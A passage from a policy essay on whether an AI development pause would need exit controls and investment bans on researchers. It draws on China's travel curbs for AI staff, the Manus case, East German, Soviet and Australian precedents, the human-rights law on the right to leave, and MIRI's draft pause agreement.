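| Is already in Paris when Washington turns to passports | May lose hers | Keeps his |

If BIS refuses the American a licence, she can stay, or go and risk prison whenever she returns. She could also renounce her citizenship in Paris before starting work, but would then need a visa to see her family. She will probably stay unless the offer is extraordinary or she feels strongly about the work.

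The rule instead encourages the Indian engineer to move to Paris, where he can do the same work legally. In San Francisco he needs permission even to help with that work remotely, and if the pause costs him his job, he generally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. To keep him, his American employer would have to move him to permitted work quickly and pay him well, and the government could offer him a green card. But a green card would also make him subject to the rule abroad, so he might turn it down if he expected to leave.

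US export rules could cover some of the knowledge of an Indian researcher who moves from an American laboratory to one in Paris. If the US government put secret training methods on its export control list, he would need a licence to reveal them there, because American-origin technology stays under US control when a foreigner takes it abroad. But officials would have to prove that he had used a listed method and not his own judgement, and the French laboratory would have no reason to help them. India could instead forbid its citizens to work above the pause's limit anywhere in the world, and its courts could punish him when he went home, but a government that did this would already have accepted much of what the pause requires.

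## States that have kept their experts from leaving

Exit controls can stop an engineer from leaving for a job in Paris, whereas an assistance rule can only make that job a crime. China already applies exit controls to some of its AI staff, though to protect its AI industry rather than to pause it. Chinese authorities built up these controls over about eighteen months. They published the latest border rules and their order against Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus, but most of what outsiders know about the other measures comes from journalists who quote unnamed sources.

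### China's approvals for AI staff

Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not forbidden it. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* gives data leaks, theft of technology and poaching of staff as the reported reasons for the advice. According to the Journal, officials also feared that Washington might have an executive arrested and use him as a bargaining chip. Canada had detained Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request in 2018.

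By May 2026, certain people doing advanced AI work at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. State-owned companies in China have long held their senior executives' passports, and the government has for years restricted travel by nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers, but it had seldom restricted travel by employees of private companies. Officials reportedly choose people for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer, so a young researcher might need approval when her manager does not. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

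A list of names is much easier to enforce than a closed border. Scher and colleagues counted only 544 named contributors to the models they examined from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and a border officer can check a passport against a few thousand names in seconds. But it is hard to know whom to list. Much of China's best AI talent emerged only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and officials may not notice a researcher until her model succeeds. Engineers who expect to be listed also have a reason to leave early. Bloomberg raised this possibility but had no figures on how many engineers were leaving early.

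### The Manus case

Manus had already left China when Beijing intervened. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched an AI agent that uses other companies' models to browse the internet and write reports. That July it moved its headquarters to Singapore and took its team out of China, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reported that it also laid off staff in China. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* explains the move as a way around American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Meta bought the company in December for $2 billion.

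Chinese authorities summoned the founders in March 2026 and barred them from leaving the country, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The ban covered Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist.

On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, publicly prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw it. Its statement was one line long (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under review rules that took effect in 2021.

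Singapore did not defend Manus's right to move. Chee Hong Tat, its minister for national development, said in July that Singapore does not decide whether a technology company may leave its home country (Caixin's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026)). Meta had already begun to separate the two businesses, keeping Manus and its staff out of its internal data systems from the start of June (The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026)). Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back for $2 billion, and the founders were running it as an independent company again on 1 September (Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026)).

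In mid-August Beijing was planning to lift the travel ban because Manus had cancelled the sale, RTP reported. Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September for the launch of a new version of the product, so his ban had lasted less than seven months. A person familiar with the matter told Lianhe Zaobao that Ji could travel again too. In October the company raised more than $500 million in a round led by a Chinese private equity fund and the investment firm IDG. It kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised that day were in Beijing.

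The government got the result it wanted, though it is hard to say how much the travel ban contributed. Beijing had other ways to put pressure on Meta, which earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024. The ban also depended on the two founders being in China. The next founder to move abroad will know about Manus and may ignore a summons.

A pause would also be harder to restore than ownership of a company. Manus's old shareholders could return Meta's money, but Meta's engineers would still know whatever they had learned from Manus in the five months before the companies separated.

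### The rules in force since September 2026

China's new regulation on leaving and entering the country took effect on 15 September. Premier Li Qiang had signed it in July, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Much of it concerns travel warnings, visa applications and immigration agents, and only one sentence matters to AI staff. It says that the commerce ministry and other central departments may forbid Chinese citizens to leave if they break rules on export control, technology trade or other matters "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security", according to the English text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

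Lawyers do not fully agree on how far this goes. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, argue that a person must first have broken a rule, so the authorities cannot use the clause against an engineer merely because of her job or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade controls, reads the article more broadly in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), as a clear legal basis for exit bans on anyone who might threaten national security, even if they have not broken export law. It also mentions the reported ban on Manus's chief executive.

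The wording supports Song and Guan, but it gives officials wide discretion. The rule a person breaks doesn't have to concern exports, and the danger only has to be possible. An older law, in force since 2013, lets central departments bar citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security, even if they have broken no rule. That law could have covered the Manus founders, though no authority has explained the basis for their ban.

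The clause sets no time limit, although the same article sets bans for passport fraud or for endangering national security while abroad at six months to three years. The authorities must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless telling her could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Because the clause itself concerns security, an engineer might not learn of her ban until she reaches the airport.

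Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that only actual cases would show outsiders how Beijing uses these powers (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)). The Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) had found no reported use of the technology clause by 6 November.

The clause may affect people mainly through their employers. Song and Guan advise companies to consider, before staff travel, whether remote access or even a conversation abroad could transfer controlled technology. They single out core teams that relocate and employees who join foreign competitors. Cautious companies might therefore stop many trips that the government would have allowed, much as American equipment makers pulled staff out of Yangtze Memory in 2022.

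Song and Guan point out that the regulation did not create a general system of exit approvals. The approvals Bloomberg described must therefore have another basis, which Beijing has not published.

| | Technology clause of September 2026 | Approvals for AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Published regulation | Unnamed sources, reported by Bloomberg |
| Whom it covers | Citizens who break a relevant rule and may endanger industrial or technological security | People whom officials consider important to the country |
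| Effect | The person may not leave | The person may leave if officials approve |
| Duration | No fixed limit | Not reported |
| Challenge | Written reasons and a remedy, except in security and criminal cases | No published procedure |

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that China had extended its travel approvals to relatives. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives must get permission even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Government departments had already told several people about the requirement, but it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone on the list.

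A government can more safely let an expert travel if it restricts her family's travel. A researcher who goes to a conference in Vancouver is less likely to stay there if her husband and children are in Beijing and cannot follow. The government can then approve more of the business trips its companies need. However, this also restricts relatives who know nothing about AI.

### Have the controls kept people in China?

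Nobody has measured how the 2026 controls affected recruitment or emigration, and the best available data cover the period just before them. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) summarises a Carnegie China study of 10,280 researchers, about 40 per cent of the authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Of those with a first degree from China, 69 per cent worked there, up from 57 per cent in 2022. The study attributes this to better opportunities at home and probably also to American barriers to entry. Damien Ma, one of its authors, said Chinese salaries had come fairly close to those in Silicon Valley. China was already keeping more of its researchers before Bloomberg reported any approvals for private AI staff.

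Exit controls do not reach researchers who already work abroad, and the study also gives a sense of how many there are. About 57 per cent of the sample had taken their first degree in China, and 31 per cent of those worked elsewhere. That is about 1,800 researchers whom the Chinese government cannot stop at a border unless they visit, and the controls may discourage them from visiting. Toby Walsh, an AI expert at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian Computer Society that China had been very good at bringing researchers home, but that these trips might now be "one way journeys".

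China would find it hard to recruit foreigners to replace the researchers it lost. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, despite China's generous grants and new visa for scientists, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Carnegie's percentages imply that about 96 per cent of the sampled researchers working in China had also taken their first degree there.

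Start-up founders seem more inclined to leave than these figures suggest. In late 2026 Hindustan Times found that Chinese entrepreneurs were still moving to Singapore, though more discreetly. Some companies combined Chinese and foreign founders, and some founders arrived with only an idea and built their companies in Singapore. Several new arrivals gave the reported restrictions on relatives as a reason not to go back, and one described China as "suffocating".

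These are anecdotes, and the founders also had strong commercial reasons to go. The managers of one Singapore company thought it would be worth ten to fifteen times as much in America as in China. Chinese AI companies were in a price war at home, and Beijing's limits on American investment made it harder to raise money. Manus, on the other hand, had little trouble attracting applicants to China. Xiao said about a thousand people sent résumés within a day of its September launch.

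### East Germany before and after 1961

Before it built the Berlin Wall, East Germany tried to keep its skilled workers by law. About 2.7 million people left for the West between 1949 and August 1961, from a country of some 18 million. Those who left after 1954 included about 17,000 engineers and technicians and more than 3,000 doctors. The government had fortified its border with West Germany in 1952, but anyone who reached East Berlin could still take a train to the western half of the city.

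In December 1957 East Germany made leaving without permission a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Departures fell from about 262,000 in 1957 to 204,000 in 1958 and 144,000 in 1959, then rose to 199,000 in 1960. The law may have deterred some people, but the police could punish only those they caught on the way, and West Germany gave citizenship to everyone who arrived.

On 13 August 1961 East Germany closed the border inside Berlin and began to build the Wall. From then until the end of 1988 about 40,000 people got across the fortified border, roughly 1,500 a year. Others left with permission or did not return from trips. At least 140 people died at the Wall in Berlin alone. The government relaxed its rules for people whose work it did not need, and from 1964 it let pensioners visit relatives in the West.

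The Berlin Wall worked for 28 years partly because East Germany's allies guarded their own borders with the West. In September 1989 one of those allies, Hungary, gave East Germans a way around the Wall by letting them cross into Austria, and tens of thousands did so. The Wall opened two months later.

### Soviet exit visas and the tax on graduates

The Soviet Union required an exit visa for travel abroad. Most people who applied to emigrate in the 1970s were Jews, and they generally needed an invitation from a relative in Israel and a reference from their employer. Asking for the reference revealed that they wanted to leave, and many lost their jobs long before they got an answer. Officials often turned down scientists on the grounds that they knew state secrets. Alexander Lerner, a prominent specialist in cybernetics, applied in 1971 and could not leave until 1988.

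In August 1972 the Soviet government began to charge emigrants for their education. A graduate of Moscow State University owed 12,200 roubles, nearly eight years of average pay, and anyone with a higher degree owed more. Such a tax lets a state say that people are free to leave even though most of them can't afford to. But relatives and supporters abroad could pay it, so it also brought in foreign money.

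Senator Henry Jackson responded in October 1972 by proposing to deny normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration or charged more than a nominal fee for it. The Soviet leaders wanted better trade terms and stopped collecting the tax in March 1973, before Congress had voted on the final law. The Jackson–Vanik amendment still became law in January 1975, and the Soviet government then rejected the accompanying trade agreement.

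Emigration did not follow the tax closely. About 32,000 Jews left in 1972 and 35,000 in 1973, but only 13,000 in 1975, when the tax was no longer in use. The number rose above 51,000 in 1979 and fell below 1,000 in 1984, after relations with the United States collapsed. Foreign pressure ended the most visible restriction, but officials could still approve or refuse as many visa applicants as they liked. China's approvals would probably be just as hard to judge from outside, because the government can tighten them without changing any published rule.

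### Australia's ban of 2020–21

On 25 March 2020, Australia barred its citizens and permanent residents from going abroad without an exemption. The government wanted to keep travellers from catching the coronavirus and bringing it home. Breaking the ban could lead to five years in prison. By mid-August officials had received 104,785 requests for exemptions and approved 34,379, about a third. The ban ended on 1 November 2021.

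The ban on leaving Australia was easy to enforce because the country has no land border and few flights were leaving. Airlines could refuse to board anyone without an exemption. Many Australians also supported the ban. In a 2021 poll by the Lowy Institute, a research institute in Sydney, 41 per cent wanted to keep the policy and another 40 per cent would have let only vaccinated people leave freely.

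LibertyWorks, a libertarian group, challenged Australia's ban on overseas travel in the Federal Court. It argued that the Biosecurity Act allowed officials to stop people from leaving only through individual orders, which come with safeguards. The court rejected this argument in June 2021. It accepted that the restrictions were harsh, but found that Parliament had given the health minister the power to impose them on everyone. The government had to renew the emergency behind the ban at least every three months, or the ban would have lapsed.

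The Australian exemptions were almost the opposite of what a pause would need. People could apply to leave if they had a compelling reason to stay abroad for at least three months, since they would not soon return and need a place in quarantine. A two-week holiday did not qualify. A pause could allow such holidays but would have to restrict long stays. Officials would have to judge what each traveller planned to do abroad, which is much harder than barring nearly everyone from leaving.

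### Applying these controls to a pause

A state in a pause would need to keep a few thousand people at most from leaving, so China's list is a better model for it than the Berlin Wall. The United States could check such a list at its airports, because airlines already send it the names of departing passengers, but it does not routinely stop people who leave by land. A listed engineer could drive from Seattle to Vancouver and fly to Paris unless Canada agreed to enforce the list. East Germany could rely on its allies to help enforce its exit restrictions until 1989, but Canada would be outside a limited pause and might prefer to offer the engineer a job.

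An American list would also have to withstand legal challenges. The Chinese authorities can reportedly add people because of their importance, and relatives because of a marriage, without showing that any of them has done anything wrong. An American on a similar list could sue immediately and ask for the government's reasons. The Australian case suggests that a court may accept a broad ban during an emergency, but that ruling came more than a year after the ban began, so a short pause could end before a court ruled on it.

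A long pause would make it difficult to decide when to let people leave the country. Most exit bans based on secrecy can expire because secrets go out of date. Russia's 1996 law, for example, limits them to five years after a person last had access to secrets, or ten if a commission extends the period. During a pause, an engineer's secrets would stay valuable for much longer. The government could let everyone leave at the end of a pause of six or twelve months, but if the pause had no fixed end, officials could always find a reason to refuse, as they did with Lerner for about sixteen years.

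## Whether such controls make a pause autocratic

Ball's fourth question points out that autocracies commonly use capital controls and revoke passports, but he doesn't say what should follow from the resemblance. As an argument against a limited pause, it needs three premises:

1. A pause in one or two countries needs controls on investment abroad and on researchers who want to leave.
2. Such controls are typical of autocracies.
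3. If a policy needs measures that are typical of autocracies, that counts against the policy.

### Whether a limited pause needs the controls

The first premise is too strong. A ban on investment in frontier AI abroad could replace general capital controls, and an assistance rule could achieve much of what an exit ban would while leaving engineers free to travel.

An assistance rule has little effect on Americans who leave for good, and none on foreign engineers who go home. If many people left, a government that wanted to stop them would have to consider exit controls. It would be more tempted to impose them as better algorithms let foreign laboratories do more with the chips they already had. A pause of six or twelve months could probably work without exit controls, but an open-ended pause in two countries might eventually need either exit controls or more member countries.

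### Whether only autocracies use them

Capital controls are poor evidence of autocracy, since Britain and France kept them for decades after 1945. Exit controls on experts are much better evidence. According to Utrecht University's *Article 13*, the Soviet Union fiercely opposed the right to leave a country when the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and abstained from the 1948 vote on the Declaration.

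In *Case of Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights compared the laws of Council of Europe members. It found that the founding members had not restricted their citizens' private travel since the Council began. As they became democracies, Hungary, Poland, Estonia and other former communist states had dropped their travel restrictions on people who knew state secrets. Only Russia, Azerbaijan, Armenia and Ukraine still had such restrictions, and Armenia and Ukraine applied them only to permanent emigration.

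Democracies sometimes make their citizens ask permission to leave, as Australia did during the pandemic. Euronews (2026) reported that a German law that took effect in January 2026 required men aged 17 to 45 to get the armed forces' approval before spending more than three months abroad. But the law also obliged the military to grant approval, according to *German men need military permit for extended stays abroad* (Mazumdaru, 2026). Because officials couldn't refuse the permit, the requirement was closer to a duty to report than to an exit ban.

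The second premise is therefore mostly true of exit controls but mostly false of investment controls. Even where it is true, a resemblance to autocracies proves little by itself, because autocracies also license doctors and collect taxes. The resemblance could count against a pause if the measure is wrong in itself, requires powers that a later government would abuse, or shows that people have not consented to the policy.

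### The human right to leave

Whether exit controls are wrong in themselves is partly a legal question. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. The Declaration is not a treaty, but Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes the right binding on states that ratify the Covenant. Those states may restrict the right only by law, and only when necessary to protect national security, public order, public health, morals or other people's rights.

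The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992, but the Senate declared that American courts could not apply these articles without further legislation. An American engineer would have to rely on the Constitution instead. China signed the Covenant in 1998 and has not ratified it. For a bilateral pause, the Covenant is therefore more useful for judging a rule than for overturning one.

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors compliance with the Covenant, explains how to apply that standard in *General Comment No. 27* (1999). In its view, a law that restricts leaving a country must use precise criteria and must not give officials "unfettered discretion". The restriction must help to achieve its purpose, be the mildest measure that would do so, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. Officials must give reasons for the restriction, and any proceedings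 must be quick.

The Committee adds that a state may not make the freedom to leave depend on the traveller's purpose or length of stay. Because the Committee also accepts restrictions that pass its test, this probably means that the government has to justify stopping an engineer from leaving, rather than the engineer having to justify her trip. A law that lets engineers take holidays abroad but not jobs seems to break the rule, but on this reading it could be allowed if it passed the test.

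In the passage most relevant to AI researchers, the Committee says that a government may not keep someone in the country merely because she knows state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights agreed, under a European treaty with almost identical wording, in the case of Arkadiy Bartik, who had worked for a Russian state agency that developed rockets. He resigned in 1996, and the next year the authorities refused him a passport for foreign travel until 2001, although he only wanted to visit his sick father in Germany.

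The judges ruled unanimously for Bartik. They reasoned that a travel ban had once helped to protect secrets because the Soviet state also censored letters and forbade unsupervised contact with foreigners. Once those rules were gone, he could have passed on secrets without leaving Russia, so the ban no longer protected them. The Russian courts had asked only whether his information was still sensitive, and never considered whether a milder measure would be enough.

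An AI engineer could email her company's training methods to Paris just as easily. Her skill in running large training jobs is harder to put in an email, but she could share much of it in video calls. Bartik, however, wanted to make a private visit, and a government would have a stronger case against an engineer who was leaving to join a laboratory above the limit.

### Three possible rules

A licence for work abroad comes closest to passing. It barely restricts leaving, since the engineer can move to Paris and take almost any other job there. It does limit her choice of work, a right under Article 6 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (text on Refworld). China has ratified that covenant and the United States has not, while the reverse is true of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But states already limit the right to choose one's work,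 for example by forbidding chemists to make nerve gas.

The pause's compute limit would give the licence rule a precise criterion. The rule's weak point is that the American export-control statute exempts licensing decisions from most ordinary judicial review. An engineer who was refused a licence could appeal within the Commerce Department but would find it hard to get her case before a judge. The Covenant does allow administrative bodies, as well as courts, to decide on remedies, as long as the remedies are effective. Congress could resolve the problem by adding a right of appeal to a court.

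Travel approval for a named list is much harder to justify. In its guide to its own decisions, the European Court of Human Rights says that having to seek permission for every departure is incompatible with freedom of movement. The requirement interferes with that freedom even if officials approve every request, although a good enough reason can still justify it. The court has accepted some short restrictions, such as the closure of part of Genoa to non-residents for five days during a 2001 summit. A judge could review that closure, and a list that lasted as long as a pause would be a far heavier burden.

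China's reported criterion, a person's importance to the country, would fail the Committee's demand for precision. China's rule for spouses and children would also fail, because it restricts people who know nothing about AI. A democracy could list only engineers who had recently worked with a frontier model's weights, and approve every trip unless officials persuaded a judge within a few days that the traveller meant to join a laboratory above the limit. But officials with that kind of evidence could ask the judge for an order against that one person and would not need a list. The list might still be useful in the first weeks of a pause, before officials knew whom to investigate.

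An exit ban on the whole profession fails almost every part of the test. It would stop an engineer from going to her sister's wedding abroad. It would also make leaving the country an exception rather than a right, which the UN Human Rights Committee explicitly forbids. A licence rule is milder and also covers remote work.

A government could try to avoid the ordinary test by declaring an emergency. Article 4 of the Covenant lets states suspend some rights, including the right to leave, when an emergency "threatens the life of the nation". People who believe superintelligence could kill everyone would say it plainly meets this condition. However, the government may do only what the situation strictly requires, so the option of a milder rule would still count against the ban.

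The best argument for going beyond a licence is that a licence doesn't deter an engineer who intends to leave for good and isn't afraid of a penalty at home. A court might reasonably hold her passport if officials could show what she planned, but this would not justify holding her colleagues' passports.

### Whether the powers would outlast the pause

A rule can pass the legal test when Congress enacts it and still become dangerous later. Russia's ban on travel by people who knew state secrets long outlasted its original purpose. The Council of Europe expected Russia to lift the ban immediately when it joined in 1996, but a new law that August kept it in place. Russia lost the Bartik case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2006 and a similar one in 2011. In *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), the court found that the law still had not changed. The next year, Russia's Supreme Court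 refused to overturn a ban that kept a former security officer in the country until 2021, according to a case summary on Lexploria.

Russia was becoming more autocratic during those years, so its case is weak evidence of what would happen in a democracy. But democracies have also been slow to give up emergency powers. Britain introduced exchange controls at the start of the Second World War and kept them for 40 years. The main American export-control law expired in August 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a new law in 2018. These powers lasted far longer than planned, but neither country became an autocracy because of them.

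Powers over individuals have done more obvious damage, as when the State Department refused passports to suspected Communists. A government with an AI travel list might use it to stop an engineer from telling a foreign parliament about safety failures at home. Assistance rules give officials fewer opportunities for such abuse. The American nuclear rule has been in force since 1954 and has not become a general control on where engineers may go.

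The German permit recently tested how well a democracy can correct itself. The restriction had applied only in a state of tension or defence until the new law extended it to peacetime. Few people noticed for about three months, until the Frankfurter Rundschau reported it. After several days of criticism, the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said he was suspending the requirement, according to DW's *German Bundeswehr says military-aged men can travel freely* (2026). A legal expert at the broadcaster ARD thought he had no choice, because requiring permits without conscription would seriously infringe young men's rights. But the suspension holds only as long as military service is voluntary, so a later government could use the power again.

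The risk of abuse also depends on how long the pause lasts. One commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that an indefinite pause would lead to a police state over decades, because governments would have to keep tightening restrictions to stop people from building AI anywhere. Another replied that the pauses actually proposed would end once regulations were in place, and doubted that dictatorship was much more likely under a pause than in a world where governments or large companies controlled very powerful AI. The reply is persuasive for a pause of a year or two. For a much longer one, the first commenter is probably right about the pressure to tighten the rules, since a dangerous model would need fewer and fewer chips.

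An expiry date would reduce the risk that these controls make a pause autocratic. It works best if the legislature has to vote for each renewal, because a president who can renew a power alone usually will. Congress could also bar emergency declarations from extending the law. In Russia, the ban on each person had an end date but the law did not, so new people kept coming under it. A pause law would need an end date for each person's restrictions and for the law itself.

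Courts help only if they act faster than the Australian court did during the pandemic. A law could require a judge to approve any order that bars someone from leaving the country, and could cancel the order automatically if no judge approved it within days.

Compensation could make officials more careful about whom they restrict, but only if the sums are large. Bartik received €3,000 for more than four years without a passport, and the applicants in the 2018 case received between €3,500 and €5,000 each, too little to make a government change its law. If officials had to pay each listed engineer $1 million a year, a list of 500 would cost $500 million a year. Officials would then have to defend the length of the list in every budget, though a rich government might still decide to pay.

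### Whether people have consented

East Germany needed a wall because so many of its citizens rejected the state. A pause would not face opposition on that scale. Even if all 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies were American and wanted to leave, they would be about one American in 70,000. Most laws bind some people who dislike them. A need to keep engineers in the country would show that some engineers objected, but most of the public might still approve. A mass departure would be more worrying because these engineers know the technology well, although many of them would lose money in a pause.

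Polls suggest that most Americans want slower AI progress. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right pace and 8 per cent too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". In August 2023, 72 per cent of voters already wanted to slow AI down, according to a poll described in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

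However, there is much less support for stopping. A survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026 found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). A pause by the United States alone would conflict with the second view, because China would catch up. A pause by both countries would still be a stop, but it fits both views somewhat better because it would halt the race while the United States was ahead.

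None of these polls asked about a ban on investing abroad or a duty to get permission to travel. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast has not agreed to either, and might change her mind on learning that a pause needed them. In Germany, the Green politician Britta Haßelmann warned that the travel permit put public support for the whole military service law at risk, DW reported. American voters also disagree about who should regulate AI. In a December 2025 survey, only 11 per cent chose the president, while 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent the states and 24 per cent Congress (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*). An exit list run by federal agencies would give the president much of this power, though few voters want him to have it.

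American polls also cannot show whether people in China would consent to a bilateral pause. Their government could impose travel controls without asking them, and has reportedly done so already. Even if a large majority favoured the controls, they could still be wrong, because the right to leave exists partly to protect individuals from majorities.

### How much liberty a great danger can outweigh

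The philosopher Kieran Oberman argues in *Emigration in a Time of Cholera* (2016) that a state may restrict emigration in an emergency if there is convincing evidence that this is necessary and would prevent severe harm, and if the restriction is proportionate to that harm. He points out that governments may quarantine people during an epidemic, so the freedom to move is not absolute. He is writing about doctors and other skilled workers who leave poor countries, but much of his argument also applies to a pause.

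He adds two conditions for skilled workers, because the state is forcing them to serve others. They must have a duty to help their compatriots and a duty to stay in the country to do it. These conditions would probably not apply to a pause, which would aim to stop engineers from adding to a danger, much as a quarantine does, and would not force them to work for anyone. On this point, exit controls for a pause are easier to defend than those on doctors.

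The size of the danger further strengthens the case. Suppose that keeping a few hundred engineers at home would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average. Most people would accept some limits on these well-paid engineers to save that many lives.

But the same calculation would justify far harsher measures, including imprisoning the engineers, based on a tiny probability that nobody can check, which is why the demand for convincing evidence matters. For a pause, there is little evidence that many researchers would leave, and experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Oberman himself concludes that the evidence is too uncertain to justify restricting skilled workers from leaving poor countries.

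Other philosophers set different limits on restricting emigration. *The Right of Exit (2021)*, a doctoral dissertation, defends taxing emigrants to recover a country's losses, and restricting their departure only if taxes do not work. Taxes could pay for training new doctors, but they could not undo the harm if an emigrant helped build a dangerous system, so on this view a state could restrict departure sooner under a pause. Blake (2017), in *In defence of departure*, holds that liberal states must respect the right to leave even when suspending it would give those who stay stronger institutions.

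Someone can agree with Blake and still think that AI is dangerous. If the danger is as great as supporters of a pause believe, a free state should be able to persuade most of its engineers to stay, pay the others to do something else, and persuade other countries to join. If it has to stop people from leaving, it has convinced neither the people who know the technology best nor the countries they want to move to. A state that can hold people also has less need to convince anyone. When people are free to leave, their departures give the government evidence that its policy may be wrong, and an exit ban removes that evidence.

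Oberman's remarks on the Berlin Wall support the same conclusion. East Germany may have needed the wall to keep functioning, but its government could have reformed instead, so the wall was not necessary. Similarly, if the United States and China could bring third countries into the pause, they could not claim that exit controls were necessary to make a smaller pause work. They might still reply that France had refused to join and that there was no time to persuade it.

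Even if a government persuaded the public and nearly all its engineers, the remaining fifty might be enough to start a serious competitor. Free states already stop some people from leaving, such as defendants awaiting trial, so having to stop someone is not in itself a sign of autocracy. The objection is much stronger when a state stops people who have broken no law and have not been shown to be planning to. It therefore succeeds against a ban on the profession and against most lists, but not against a licence rule backed by court orders in individual cases.

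## What a global pause would remove and what it would add

Ball's last question was whether the agreement should cover every country, or at least every country that could host large data centres. If all those countries enforced the same limit, most of the reasons for exit and investment controls would disappear. The Paris laboratory that offered jobs to two engineers in San Francisco would be as illegal as one in California. The American engineer could move to France and the Indian engineer could go home, because neither would find lawful work above the limit there.

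Governments would also find it easier to punish people who broke the rules. The banned work would be a crime in both France and the United States, so France could prosecute an American engineer or extradite her. The United States would have little reason to stop her from leaving, because French police could arrest her there. Investors would have no lawful frontier laboratory to fund abroad, and the United States could leave their other AI investments alone because each country they invested in would enforce the limit itself.

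If the aim is to avoid controls at the border, the answer to Ball's question is therefore yes. But a global pause that lasted for years would need controls on chips and research inside every member country, and a way to deal with countries that refused to join. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written the most detailed plan for one, a fifteen-article draft agreement published in November 2025. They want the pause to last until superintelligence is safe to build, which could take decades.

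### How MIRI's draft agreement would work

The United States and China would lead the coalition and invite every other country to join. They would form an Executive Council, which could admit more members later. A technical body would write the detailed rules, and either country could veto them. The council could amend the agreement by consensus. Coalition members outside the council could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

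The limits on training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |

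The ban's threshold is a tenth of the limit PauseAI proposed. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train successors of the same size or make large changes to the old ones.

The middle range would bring inspectors into fairly ordinary work. If a French company wanted to train a translation model with 10²³ operations, the technical body would have to see the code and the training data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the data centre, and either could refuse.

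Members would have to house any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents at a monitored site, though private owners could keep their chips. Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed with low-precision arithmetic would perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model in secret, but training a banned one would be impractical.

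Under the draft's timetable, governments would start with the largest clusters, monitoring all those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The smallest would take about two years to find, because they use too little power to show up on satellite images or in electricity records. Article V gives members only 120 days to register all of them, which seems too short given this timetable.

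### Money and travel under the draft

None of the fifteen articles stops a researcher from leaving a country. The draft's investment ban and assistance rule are narrow. Members must not help with prohibited research anywhere, including by funding, hosting or teaching it. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. All three governments would have to stop their part of the work. Investors would not need permission to put money into a lawful AI company in another member country.

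The draft also protects the freedom of whistleblowers and their families to travel. Members may not punish a whistleblower by restricting her movement or cancelling her visa, and they must offer asylum to her and her family. A Chinese engineer who reported hidden chips could claim asylum in the United States, and Beijing could not stop her relatives from leaving in retaliation. Beijing reportedly restricts travel by researchers' families, so it might find this one of the hardest articles to accept.

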